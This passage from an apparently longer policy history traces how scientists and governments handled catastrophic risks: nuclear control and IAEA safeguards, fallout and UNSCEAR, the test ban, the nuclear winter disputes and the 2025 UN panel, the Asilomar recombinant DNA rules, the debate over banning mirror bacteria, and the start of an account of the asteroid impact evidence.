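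The plan failed despite agreement among experts. That autumn the commission's scientific committee, which had Soviet members, found no scientific reason to think effective control technically impossible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews other scholars' explanations for the failure, including Cold War tension, excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Some scholars hold that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. The timetable gave those leaders grounds to think so, since they would have had to stop their bomb project and admit foreign managers while the United States still had a stockpile.

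President Eisenhower revived the idea of an agency in December 1953 on a much smaller scale. Governments would donate nuclear material, and the agency would distribute it for power, medicine and research. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), now a common model in proposals for an international AI agency, began work in 1957. Its statute gave inspectors access at all times to places, records and people, but only in these cases:

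- projects for which the agency itself supplied material, equipment or other help;
- deals between countries that asked the agency to check them;
- activities that a state voluntarily opened to inspection.

If inspectors found a violation, the agency's board could report it to the Security Council. But a government that used its own uranium and engineers had no obligations to the agency.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 closed most of that gap. Every member without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, wherever the material came from. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 do not have to accept these safeguards, but they promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

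Under the treaty, inspectors keep much the kind of accounts that Franck and colleagues had imagined. For each plant and period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A near-zero difference between a plant's recorded and measured nuclear material suggests that nothing is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant handles 800 kilograms a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the error can be as much as 8 kilograms, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. Accounting cannot detect material that a state hides. Inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared work in states that accept it.

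According to one study in Hatz's review, the 1968 treaty became possible because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. This explanation is more convincing than crediting the scientists, whose case for control was just as clear in 1946. The two governments did not agree on what to limit until the 1960s, and the limit they then wanted applied mainly to other countries.

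### Fallout and the UN radiation committee

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the lithium isotopes. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of the boat's crew fell ill, and one died that September. Scientists had known about fallout since 1945, but Bravo was a focusing event because it harmed people in peacetime who had no say in the tests.

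American officials disclosed little for almost a year. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, worked out from Japanese measurements of the ash that most of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium, which makes far more fallout than fusion does. In July 1955 he joined the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and eight others in a manifesto that warned that a war with hydrogen bombs could cause human extinction and called on scientists from both blocs to meet.

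Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They estimated that the nuclear tests of the previous six years would cause about 100,000 extra cases of leukaemia and bone cancer over three decades, and said the true figure could be several times larger or smaller. The Pugwash conferences that followed had no official mandate, but they let scientists with contacts in Washington and Moscow discuss arms control privately.

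Governments had meanwhile set up an expert body of their own. In 1955 several states were calling at the UN for an end to nuclear testing. The United States and Britain backed a scientific committee, partly to deflect those calls, and on 3 December the General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). Each of its 15 member states, including both superpowers, sent a scientist as its representative. The committee gathered radiation measurements and assessed the health effects.

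Their hardest problem was whether very small doses do any harm. If harm is proportional to dose all the way down, then

expected cases = risk per unit of dose × average dose × number of people

At a modern risk estimate of about 5 per cent per sievert, a dose of one thousandth of a sievert to each of 3 billion people would cause about 150,000 fatal cancers. If doses below some threshold are harmless, the same fallout might cause none. The committee's first report, in 1958, gave estimates with and without such a threshold. The choice still affects claims about the harm from testing. IPPNW (2026), an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, gave a UN conference a figure of around one million excess cancer deaths from all nuclear tests, which depends on that choice.

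Soviet delegates wanted the 1958 report to call for an immediate end to tests, but the majority refused. The members did agree that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health. This gave supporters of a ban a statement that the testing states' own scientists had accepted.

UNSCEAR is a clear precedent for the IPCC's combination of scientists and governments, which accounts of the IPCC often call unique. Its members were states, it assessed a disputed science for the UN, and it left policy to others, 33 years before the IPCC first met. In both cases, some American officials preferred an assessment to early treaty talks. But UNSCEAR had a narrower subject than the IPCC and a small, fixed membership. It also continued after the dispute that produced it, and now has 31 member states and assesses radiation from all sources, including medicine and reactor accidents.

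### The Conference of Experts and the test ban

Opponents of a test ban argued that a government could cheat. In July and August 1958, experts from four Western and four Eastern-bloc countries met in Geneva to assess whether secret tests could be detected. They did not consider whether a ban was desirable. They agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships, recording sound and seismic waves and sampling the air for debris, could probably detect explosions down to about 5 kilotons. Underground tests were hard to identify because they resemble earthquakes. The experts expected between 20 and 100 ambiguous events a year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

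The day after the experts finished their meeting, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban and to suspend American tests for a year. All three nuclear powers had stopped testing by November, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not resume until 1961.

But their technical agreement did not last. The experts had based their seismic estimates on a single underground explosion, in Nevada in 1957. American tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than expected, so the network would leave many more earthquakes unidentified. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. American scientists saw these as ordinary corrections, but Soviet officials suspected the Americans of reopening a settled question to escape a ban. By early 1963, the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet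 territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

The three governments avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. The treaty of 5 August 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could monitor these with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no international inspectors. Less than a year earlier, the Cuban missile crisis had given the American and Soviet leaders a reason to show that they could agree. The two superpowers also gave up little by signing, and they carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

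The treaty succeeded in reducing fallout, even though France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. UNSCEAR later estimated that the average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 5 per cent of natural background radiation and had since fallen to about a twentieth of that peak. The treaty achieved much less as arms control. States adopted a complete ban in 1996, but AP reported in August 2026 that nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it had still not done so, and that the United States and Russia had threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

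### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks were writing an article on how a nuclear war would affect the ozone layer when they realised they should also consider smoke. They estimated that burning about a million square kilometres of forest would release 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke. According to *O que é inverno nuclear?*, an explainer in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, they calculated that the smoke would block 50 to 99 per cent of noon sunlight across the northern hemisphere.

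Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, added burning cities and calculated the temperature. Their main case was a war of 5,000 megatons that produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke. The dimming follows from two formulas:

optical depth = k × smoke mass ÷ area

share of direct sunlight that gets through = e^(−optical depth)

Here k is the area of light that a gram of smoke blocks, roughly 5 square metres. Spread evenly over the northern hemisphere, 225 million tonnes of smoke has an optical depth of about 4.4, so only about 1 per cent of direct sunlight reaches the ground, plus some scattered light. In the TTAPS model, temperatures in continental interiors fell to between −15 and −25 °C. A much smaller war of 100 megatons gave a similar result in the model if its targets were city centres. It produced 150 million tonnes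 of smoke, with an optical depth of about 3, and land temperatures stayed below freezing for months even in summer.

Sagan announced the findings in the Sunday magazine *Parade* on 30 October 1983 and at a conference in Washington the next day, almost eight weeks before the paper appeared in *Science*. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), Sagan concluded from them that an American first strike could set so many cities alight that the effect on the climate would threaten the United States itself, even if the Soviet Union never fired back. Edward Teller, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He did not deny that cooling was possible, but said the uncertainties were too great to be sure.

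Other critics concentrated on the model. TTAPS treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over dry land, with no winds, seasons or oceans, although it acknowledged that oceans would soften the cooling. Three-dimensional models could simulate mild sea air blowing inland. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported summer cooling of roughly 5 to 15 °C in the northern mid-latitudes, compared with about 35 °C in the main TTAPS case, and wrote that a global apocalypse now looked extremely improbable. Their result became known as "nuclear autumn". But Robert Malone and colleagues at Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, found that sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, so the smoke would last longer than TTAPS had assumed.

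Even the effects predicted by the lower estimates would ruin harvests. Some 300 scientists from about 30 countries made this point in a 1985 assessment for the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), a part of ICSU. They concluded that hunger could kill more people than the explosions, including in countries that no bomb had hit. The General Assembly then asked for a UN study in resolutions of 1985 and 1986, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists in *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The small group of experts that carried out the study also found a serious risk of worldwide environmental disruption, and its mandate ended when it delivered its report in 1988.

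### Why no standing body followed

Falling estimates do not explain why governments stopped there. Predictions of ozone loss had dropped even more sharply by 1984, yet states adopted the Vienna Convention a year later. Nuclear winter also had an international assessment. SCOPE published its findings only weeks before the Villach conference, and the same scientific federation backed both.

Nuclear winter differed from climate change, ozone depletion and fallout in one way: scientists could not monitor it, because it depended on a war that had not happened. They could measure carbon dioxide and chlorine in the air every year, and in the 1950s they had measured fallout in milk and children's teeth, so a standing committee on those risks always had new data. Once modellers had run the obvious cases of nuclear winter, a committee would have had little to review until computers improved.

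Any practical response to the risk of nuclear winter concerned the weapons themselves. In 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, told Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which were already his policies. An intergovernmental panel would have given the nuclear powers a say in its findings, while an independent panel would have had no power over those governments.

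Superinteressante says nuclear winter research contributed to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Soviet leaders referred to the research, but the treaty removed only a small part of either arsenal, and both governments had other reasons to sign. The Cold War then ended, and Ross describes nearly two decades in which most scientists and officials turned to other subjects. Sagan damaged the theory's reputation in January 1991, when he warned that burning Kuwaiti oil wells could disrupt harvests across much of Asia. The smoke stayed low and the effects were regional. Scattered oil fires were a poor test of the effects of a burning city, but few people outside the field made that distinction.

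The absence of harm in peacetime was probably the most important reason. In 1955, when fallout was landing on their own people, the nuclear powers had accepted UNSCEAR, a standing body that dealt with their weapons.

### Newer models and the American review of 2025

Alan Robock, Toon and colleagues returned to the subject in 2007 with modern climate models. They simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each used 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs, sending 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Average global temperature fell by about 1.25 °C. It fell by 7 to 8 °C when they simulated a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues used such results in crop models and estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after the larger war.

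All these figures depend on how much soot gets high enough, which is a product of several uncertain quantities:

soot aloft = area burned × fuel per unit area × share that burns × soot per unit of fuel × share that reaches the stratosphere

If each of the last four factors were half as large as assumed, the soot aloft would be one sixteenth of the estimate. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the India–Pakistan case using a detailed fire model. The simulated fire produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but only about 0.2 million reached the stratosphere, too little to change the climate much. Robock and colleagues objected that the model city was based on a suburban part of Atlanta, with far less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and that the simulation covered only the first 40 minutes of the fire. In 2020, a team at Livermore found that the outcome depended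 heavily on how much fuel the city contained.

Ross thinks the split follows institutional interests, since scientists at universities mostly find severe effects and those at weapons laboratories mostly doubt them. He also faults the laboratories for not collaborating with outside researchers. The pattern is real but has exceptions, such as Malone's work at Los Alamos, and it doesn't show who is right about how much of a modern city would burn.

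In 2021 Congress ordered a review from the National Academies, which was published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review included no modelling of its own, and its mandate excluded fallout. It found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer exist in such numbers, or that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half was more likely. It proposed four scenarios for future work, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead.

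The committee did not estimate how much cooling or how many deaths any of these scenarios would cause. It found the largest uncertainties in the fires and their smoke, and in how societies would respond. It recommended that American agencies support projects that run different models on the same problems and compare the results, a method climate scientists have long used to find out why their models disagree. The committee also wanted the agency that runs the weapons laboratories to convene experts on war scenarios and coordinate the mapping of flammable material in cities. In *Nuclear Winter Update*, a blog series, Schiff objects that relying mainly on American government agencies makes the work less transparent and neglects expertise abroad.

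The disagreement is therefore narrower than in the 1980s. Ross notes that the studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether that much would get there. Toon still considers the danger extreme. According to the announcement for his October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, though those later deaths are hard to predict.

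### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

Countries without nuclear weapons initiated the current UN study. In 2017 many of them adopted a treaty prohibiting the weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The treaty's members later appointed a Scientific Advisory Group. In December 2023 the group recommended a new UN study, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). Ireland and New Zealand introduced the resolution for the study with a coalition of 48 countries.

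| Vote in 2024 | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November | 144 | 3 | 30 |
| General Assembly, 24 December | 136 | 3 | 29 |

France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it both times, and China voted in favour. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States abstained in committee and did not vote in December, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024). Among NATO members, Germany, Canada and Norway voted yes, while Poland, Finland and Sweden abstained. Participants at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) said that Nordic governments feared such initiatives could be used to challenge NATO's policy of deterrence.

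The panel is formally independent. The secretary-general appointed its 21 members in July 2025 from government nominations and a public call, and they serve in a personal capacity. The chair is the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, a former deputy director-general of the IAEA. The panel's subjects range from radiation and climate to agriculture, health and economics, and unlike the American committee, it covers fallout. One member, Manvendra Dubey, works at Los Alamos, so the panel includes at least one scientist from the laboratories whose scientists doubt the most severe predictions.

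The panel first met in September 2025 and planned to meet every three months, according to The Japan Times. Its members consulted governments and campaigners during the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in April 2026, and UNODA scheduled further sessions in Geneva that September. It must report to the General Assembly in 2027.

The panel's credibility may depend on how it treats the dispute over soot. The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) reported that the co-deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb, told reporters at the first meeting that the panel hoped to show through science that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race. The American review does not support such a firm conclusion, and governments that voted against the panel could cite the remark as evidence that the panel had reached its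 conclusion in advance.

The panel is working while arms control weakens. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired on 5 February 2026. UN officials expect the world's stockpile of more than 12,000 warheads to grow for the first time since the Cold War, according to El Heraldo de Saltillo's *Arsenal nuclear mundial podría crecer por primera vez* (2026). The 2026 review conference ended without agreement. Pugwash reports that the nuclear powers at the conference had opposed a draft passage on the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, while most other states wanted to keep it.

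Like the experts of 1988, the panel has a mandate for a single report. The prohibition treaty's Scientific Advisory Group comes closer to a standing body, but it advises only that treaty's members. On 3 December 2026, IPPNW asked those members to renew the group's mandate.

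## Genetic engineering and mirror life: researchers who warned about their own work

The molecular biologists who warned about genetic engineering in the 1970s had not yet done the experiments that worried them and could refuse to do them. This put them in a stronger position than James Franck's group, which wrote to Washington in 1945, when the atomic bomb was almost finished and belonged to the government.

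### The experiment that Paul Berg put off

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, worked on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and to put the product into *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. In the summer of 1971 Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and the virologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that bacteria carrying tumour genes might escape and colonise people. Berg thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, so he postponed the bacterial experiment. In 1972 his laboratory joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube but did not put the product into bacteria.

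Berg's decision did not bind other researchers. In June 1973, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had combined plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics and grown the result in *E. coli*. Many laboratories could copy the method. The participants voted to have their chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, write to the National Academy of Sciences to request a study committee, and *Science* published their letter that September. The academy asked Berg to lead the committee.

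The committee went further than a study. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to hold off voluntarily from two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA assembled from different sources:

- giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins;
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

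They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The 11 signatories included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, so several of the people best placed to do the experiments were asking others to postpone them too.

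According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists had not tried to police themselves like this since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. A French group published anyway. Many scientists protested the biologists' pause, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed it. The field's small size and an upcoming meeting at which the pause might end probably helped.

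### Asilomar, February 1975

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. The National Library of Medicine puts the number of scientists at 150, while Time puts it at 134. Lawyers and journalists attended too, but almost nobody spoke for laboratory technicians, environmental groups or people who lived near the laboratories. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter arguing that researchers should not decide alone how to regulate their own work.

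The organisers limited the agenda to accidents. David Baltimore, one of them, told participants at the start that biological weapons and the alteration of human genes were peripheral to the meeting.

The scientists disagreed even about accidents. Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, now wanted the pause lifted. On the third evening, the lawyers pointed out that researchers could face very large lawsuits if their organisms hurt someone, which made an agreed standard of care more attractive. The organisers wrote a draft overnight, and the participants voted on it the next morning. Nearly all accepted its main principle, that each experiment's containment should match its risk.

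Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead with safeguards, but that a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes or DNA containing toxin genes, should wait. They expected some hazards to prove smaller or less likely than they seemed, and wanted rules that were strict at first and open to revision.

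### Matching barriers to risk

The scheme combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment kept organisms in the room and had four levels, ranging from laboratory coats and a ban on eating to airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Biological containment used bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976, NIH turned the scheme into detailed guidelines, which labelled the physical levels P1 to P4 and the biological levels EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 meant a disabled strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could pass on the inserted DNA under natural conditions. EK3 meant that tests in animals had confirmed that the strain met this limit.

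When a researcher cuts up an animal's DNA and clones the fragments in *E. coli* without knowing what each contains, the required barriers depend on the animal.

| Source of the DNA | Asilomar, 1975 | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | Low-risk laboratory, safest available bacteria | P2 with EK2 |
| Mouse | Moderate-risk laboratory, bacteria shown to grow poorly outside | P3 with EK2 |
| Monkey | As for the mouse | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |

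Mouse DNA needed stronger barriers than frog DNA because warm-blooded animals are more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. Monkey DNA needed even stronger barriers because monkeys are closer to humans, but researchers could choose to make up for a weaker barrier of one kind with a stronger one of the other. The requirements dropped once a researcher had isolated a DNA fragment and shown that it was harmless.

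The risk also depended on the volume of the culture. A dense culture holds about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so a 10-millilitre spill releases about 10 billion. With an EK2 strain, about 100 of those could pass on the inserted DNA, compared with about 100,000 in a 10-litre spill. The Asilomar participants therefore advised against growing more than 10 litres of any recombinant organism that could make a harmful product.

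The disabled bacteria did not yet exist when the scientists met. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, spent more than a year breeding a strain that needed a nutrient missing from the human gut, and NIH certified it late in 1976. Researchers could not begin many of the permitted experiments until then.

### Why the rules spread, and why they loosened

The NIH committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, had first met the day after Asilomar ended. Singer said the guidelines took its members a year and a half of intensive work. The original version legally bound only research that NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), but NIH (1976) expected other laboratories, in the United States and abroad, to adopt the guidelines, and many did.

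No international body told governments to copy the rules for genetic engineering. In each country, a few public agencies funded nearly all the research and could attach the same conditions to their grants. Scientists who had attended the Asilomar conference advised those agencies when they returned home. Britain had started before the conference, with a working party that reported in January 1975, and in 1976 it set up an advisory group that included trade unionists. Laboratories could also get the safer bacteria free, because the Asilomar participants had agreed to share them. Copying the rules cost governments little, whereas controls on CFCs threatened an existing industry.

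The rules were weaker where research depended less on public grants. Companies followed them voluntarily, and Congress considered more than a dozen bills to make them binding on everyone but passed none. One city, Cambridge, Massachusetts, did legislate. It halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976, then let them proceed in 1977 after a panel of residents without training in the field had studied the question for months.

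Evidence soon supported looser rules. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen, whatever genes researchers added. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, an experiment much like the one Berg had put off. Mice that received live bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. NIH began lowering its requirements in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by 1982.

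The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), gives more weight to competition. American scientists feared that colleagues in Europe would overtake them, and companies had begun to invest. She also points out that most of the reassuring evidence concerned one weakened strain. Both explanations can be right, since the experiments did lower the estimated risk and impatient researchers had good reason to have them done.

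The advisory committee outlasted the original worry by turning to gene therapy, one of the subjects the Asilomar organisers had set aside. NIH (1996) proposed cutting the committee's membership from 25 to 15 and holding separate conferences on gene therapy policy. In 2019, NIH replaced the committee with one on emerging biotechnologies. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes replacing the guidelines with a broader biosafety policy. The comment period closed on 19 October.

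### The Cartagena Protocol

The binding international rules that governments eventually agreed on cover trade. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in January 2000 under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, applies to living modified organisms that cross borders. Before the first shipment of modified seed for planting, for example, the exporter must notify the importing country, which carries out or requires a risk assessment and normally decides within 270 days. If the country does not answer, the exporter may not assume consent. The country can refuse the import even when the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain.

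Modified grain for food or animal feed goes through a lighter procedure, in which a country that approves a crop posts its decision in a shared database. The protocol does not require advance consent for organisms going into contained use, and it leaves out most human medicines. It therefore largely excludes the research that prompted the 1974 pause, 25 years before the treaty. Modified crops, unlike laboratory work, created a conflict between exporters and importers. The protocol entered into force in 2003 and has more than 170 parties, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all large grain exporters, have not joined.

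### Two readings of Asilomar

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a case of responsible restraint. The researchers stopped work that could have made their careers, before anyone had been hurt, and accepted rules that slowed them for years. Nobody has traced an outbreak to a recombinant organism from that research. The organisers of a 2017 conference on AI chose the same site because of the meeting's reputation.

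Critics argue that scientists kept control of the decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) and Wright's book both examine how the participants turned a broad question about what people should do with the power to redesign organisms into a technical one about laboratory safety. Jasanoff's point about labels applies here, because microbiologists are qualified to solve a problem labeled as containment.

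The critics' best evidence is that the Asilomar participants left weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting a secret programme to make weapons using the new genetics. The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force a month after the meeting, with no means of verifying compliance. Discussing weapons at Asilomar could hardly have stopped the Soviet programme, and a wider agenda might have prevented any agreement. But the participants' success on accidents is poor evidence that researchers can govern deliberate misuse, which they chose not to consider.

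### Mirror bacteria

Fifty years later, another group of biologists asked their own field to stop. Many biological molecules have a handedness, or chirality, meaning that they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Its internal chemistry should still work, because the parts would fit one another. No such organism exists, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

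Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. If a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules do not fit the body's receptors and enzymes, an infection could grow without setting off much of the usual response, in animals and plants as well as people. Most antibiotics are handed, so few would be likely to work. Viruses and microscopic predators keep natural bacteria in check, but they might be unable to infect or digest mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria would find less food than natural bacteria do, though they could still use some nutrients that have no handedness.

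*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts a 1992 warning by scientists in *Science* that mirror organisms would resist attack from normal life. Funders still treated a mirror cell as an interesting goal, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build one. Katarzyna Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a member of that team, later gave up the aim and became the first author of the 2024 warning.

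She and 37 other scientists published it in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. They said that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers", and asked funders not to support work with that goal. In the summary reprinted in Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024), they judged it likely that mirror bacteria would evade many immune mechanisms, but said only that they could not rule out lethal infections across many ecosystems.

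### The response so far

Eleven of the authors formed the advisory committee of a new nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which pays for and helps organise meetings. According to ECOticias, nearly 100 experts signed a statement in February 2025 at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar. The statement opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. In June the Institut Pasteur hosted a two-day conference, which produced the report *Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025). Meetings followed in Manchester and Washington that September, and in Singapore a year later.

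Official bodies took positions faster than they had on recombinant DNA in most countries, though few are binding:

- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- UK Research and Innovation, the British public funder, listed mirror biology among topics with potential for misuse, in what Ireland regards as a mild step. Several American funders had ruled out paying for work aimed at mirror life.
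- The UN secretary-general's Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief that UNU published, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules low.
- An American nonprofit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for national and international safeguards, as GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports.

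The firmest rule so far comes from the United States, which on 20 July 2026 banned federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous (United States Government, 2026). A footnote places the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write their own instructions. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the policy works through grants, and according to another footnote, stopping privately funded work would need new legislation.

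Governments would give up little by taking these steps. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and gave their owners a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria do not yet exist, so they have no owners to defend them, and by most accounts they would have little use. WHO considers producing mirror-image drugs their main possible benefit, but expects chemists to be able to make enough of those molecules without the bacteria.

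### What the sceptics dispute

Mirror-image molecules resist breakdown in the body, which makes them promising drugs, and researchers who work on them fear that rules on mirror life could be broad enough to cover these molecules too. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who builds mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in September 2025 that such work should continue. The blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) lists his commentary with a news report on the growing debate over restrictions.

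Much of that debate is about the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes proteins in every cell. It would simplify drug manufacture but also remove one obstacle to making a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that he would rather nobody built one but could accept one that was never put into a cell. At the Washington workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker suggested treating the mirror ribosome as a red line, and another thought it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk. The academies, which organised the workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, took no position.

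Others question the danger itself. The immunologist Perrin told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the warning did not discuss in enough depth how the immune system might respond, what makes a microbe virulent, or the many drugs available. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work, but finds the evidence on immune evasion less certain. Some of the sugar chains that immune systems use to tell self from non-self already differ in handedness between species.

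Researchers could settle part of this without making anything dangerous, by exposing immune cells to mirror-image fragments that cannot reproduce. Fady's centre has drawn up a list of such experiments. The ecological claims are harder to check. Rowe and Martin could test the fear about tumour viruses in a sealed laboratory with a few mice, but fully testing whether mirror bacteria would spread requires creating them. The case for banning their creation therefore depends on how little anyone would lose from a ban. The same reasoning does not support banning mirror molecules, because patients could lose useful drugs.

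In the Straits Times commentary *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a co-host of the Singapore meeting confirms that there is no binding global ban and that scientists have not agreed where permissible research should end. The 2024 authors thought mirror life was at least a decade away, and Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The commentary warns that it may come sooner. Earlier in 2026, University of Minnesota researchers assembled a synthetic cell of normal handedness that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations, and advances in AI could speed up the remaining work.

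In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States pursue legislation and treaties in parallel with quicker measures, because legislation and treaties take so long. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first paper and the Cartagena Protocol 25 years after Asilomar, so negotiations that start now could end after the first mirror cell becomes feasible.

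## Asteroid impacts: a warning system with agreed thresholds

Asteroid impacts have left evidence in rock, whereas biologists can only infer what mirror bacteria would do. In the late 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay near Gubbio in Italy had taken to settle. The clay marks the end of the Cretaceous period 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs and many other species died out. Walter's father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is scarce in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. Meteorite dust falls at a fairly steady rate, so the amount of iridium would indicate how long the clay took to settle. With the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, they found about 30 times the normal amount. Clay of the same age in Denmark had about 160 times, far more than steady dust could supply.

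In *Science* in June 1980 the four proposed that a single asteroid had brought the iridium. One of their estimates of its size used this formula:

mass = iridium per unit area × area of the Earth ÷ share of iridium in meteorites

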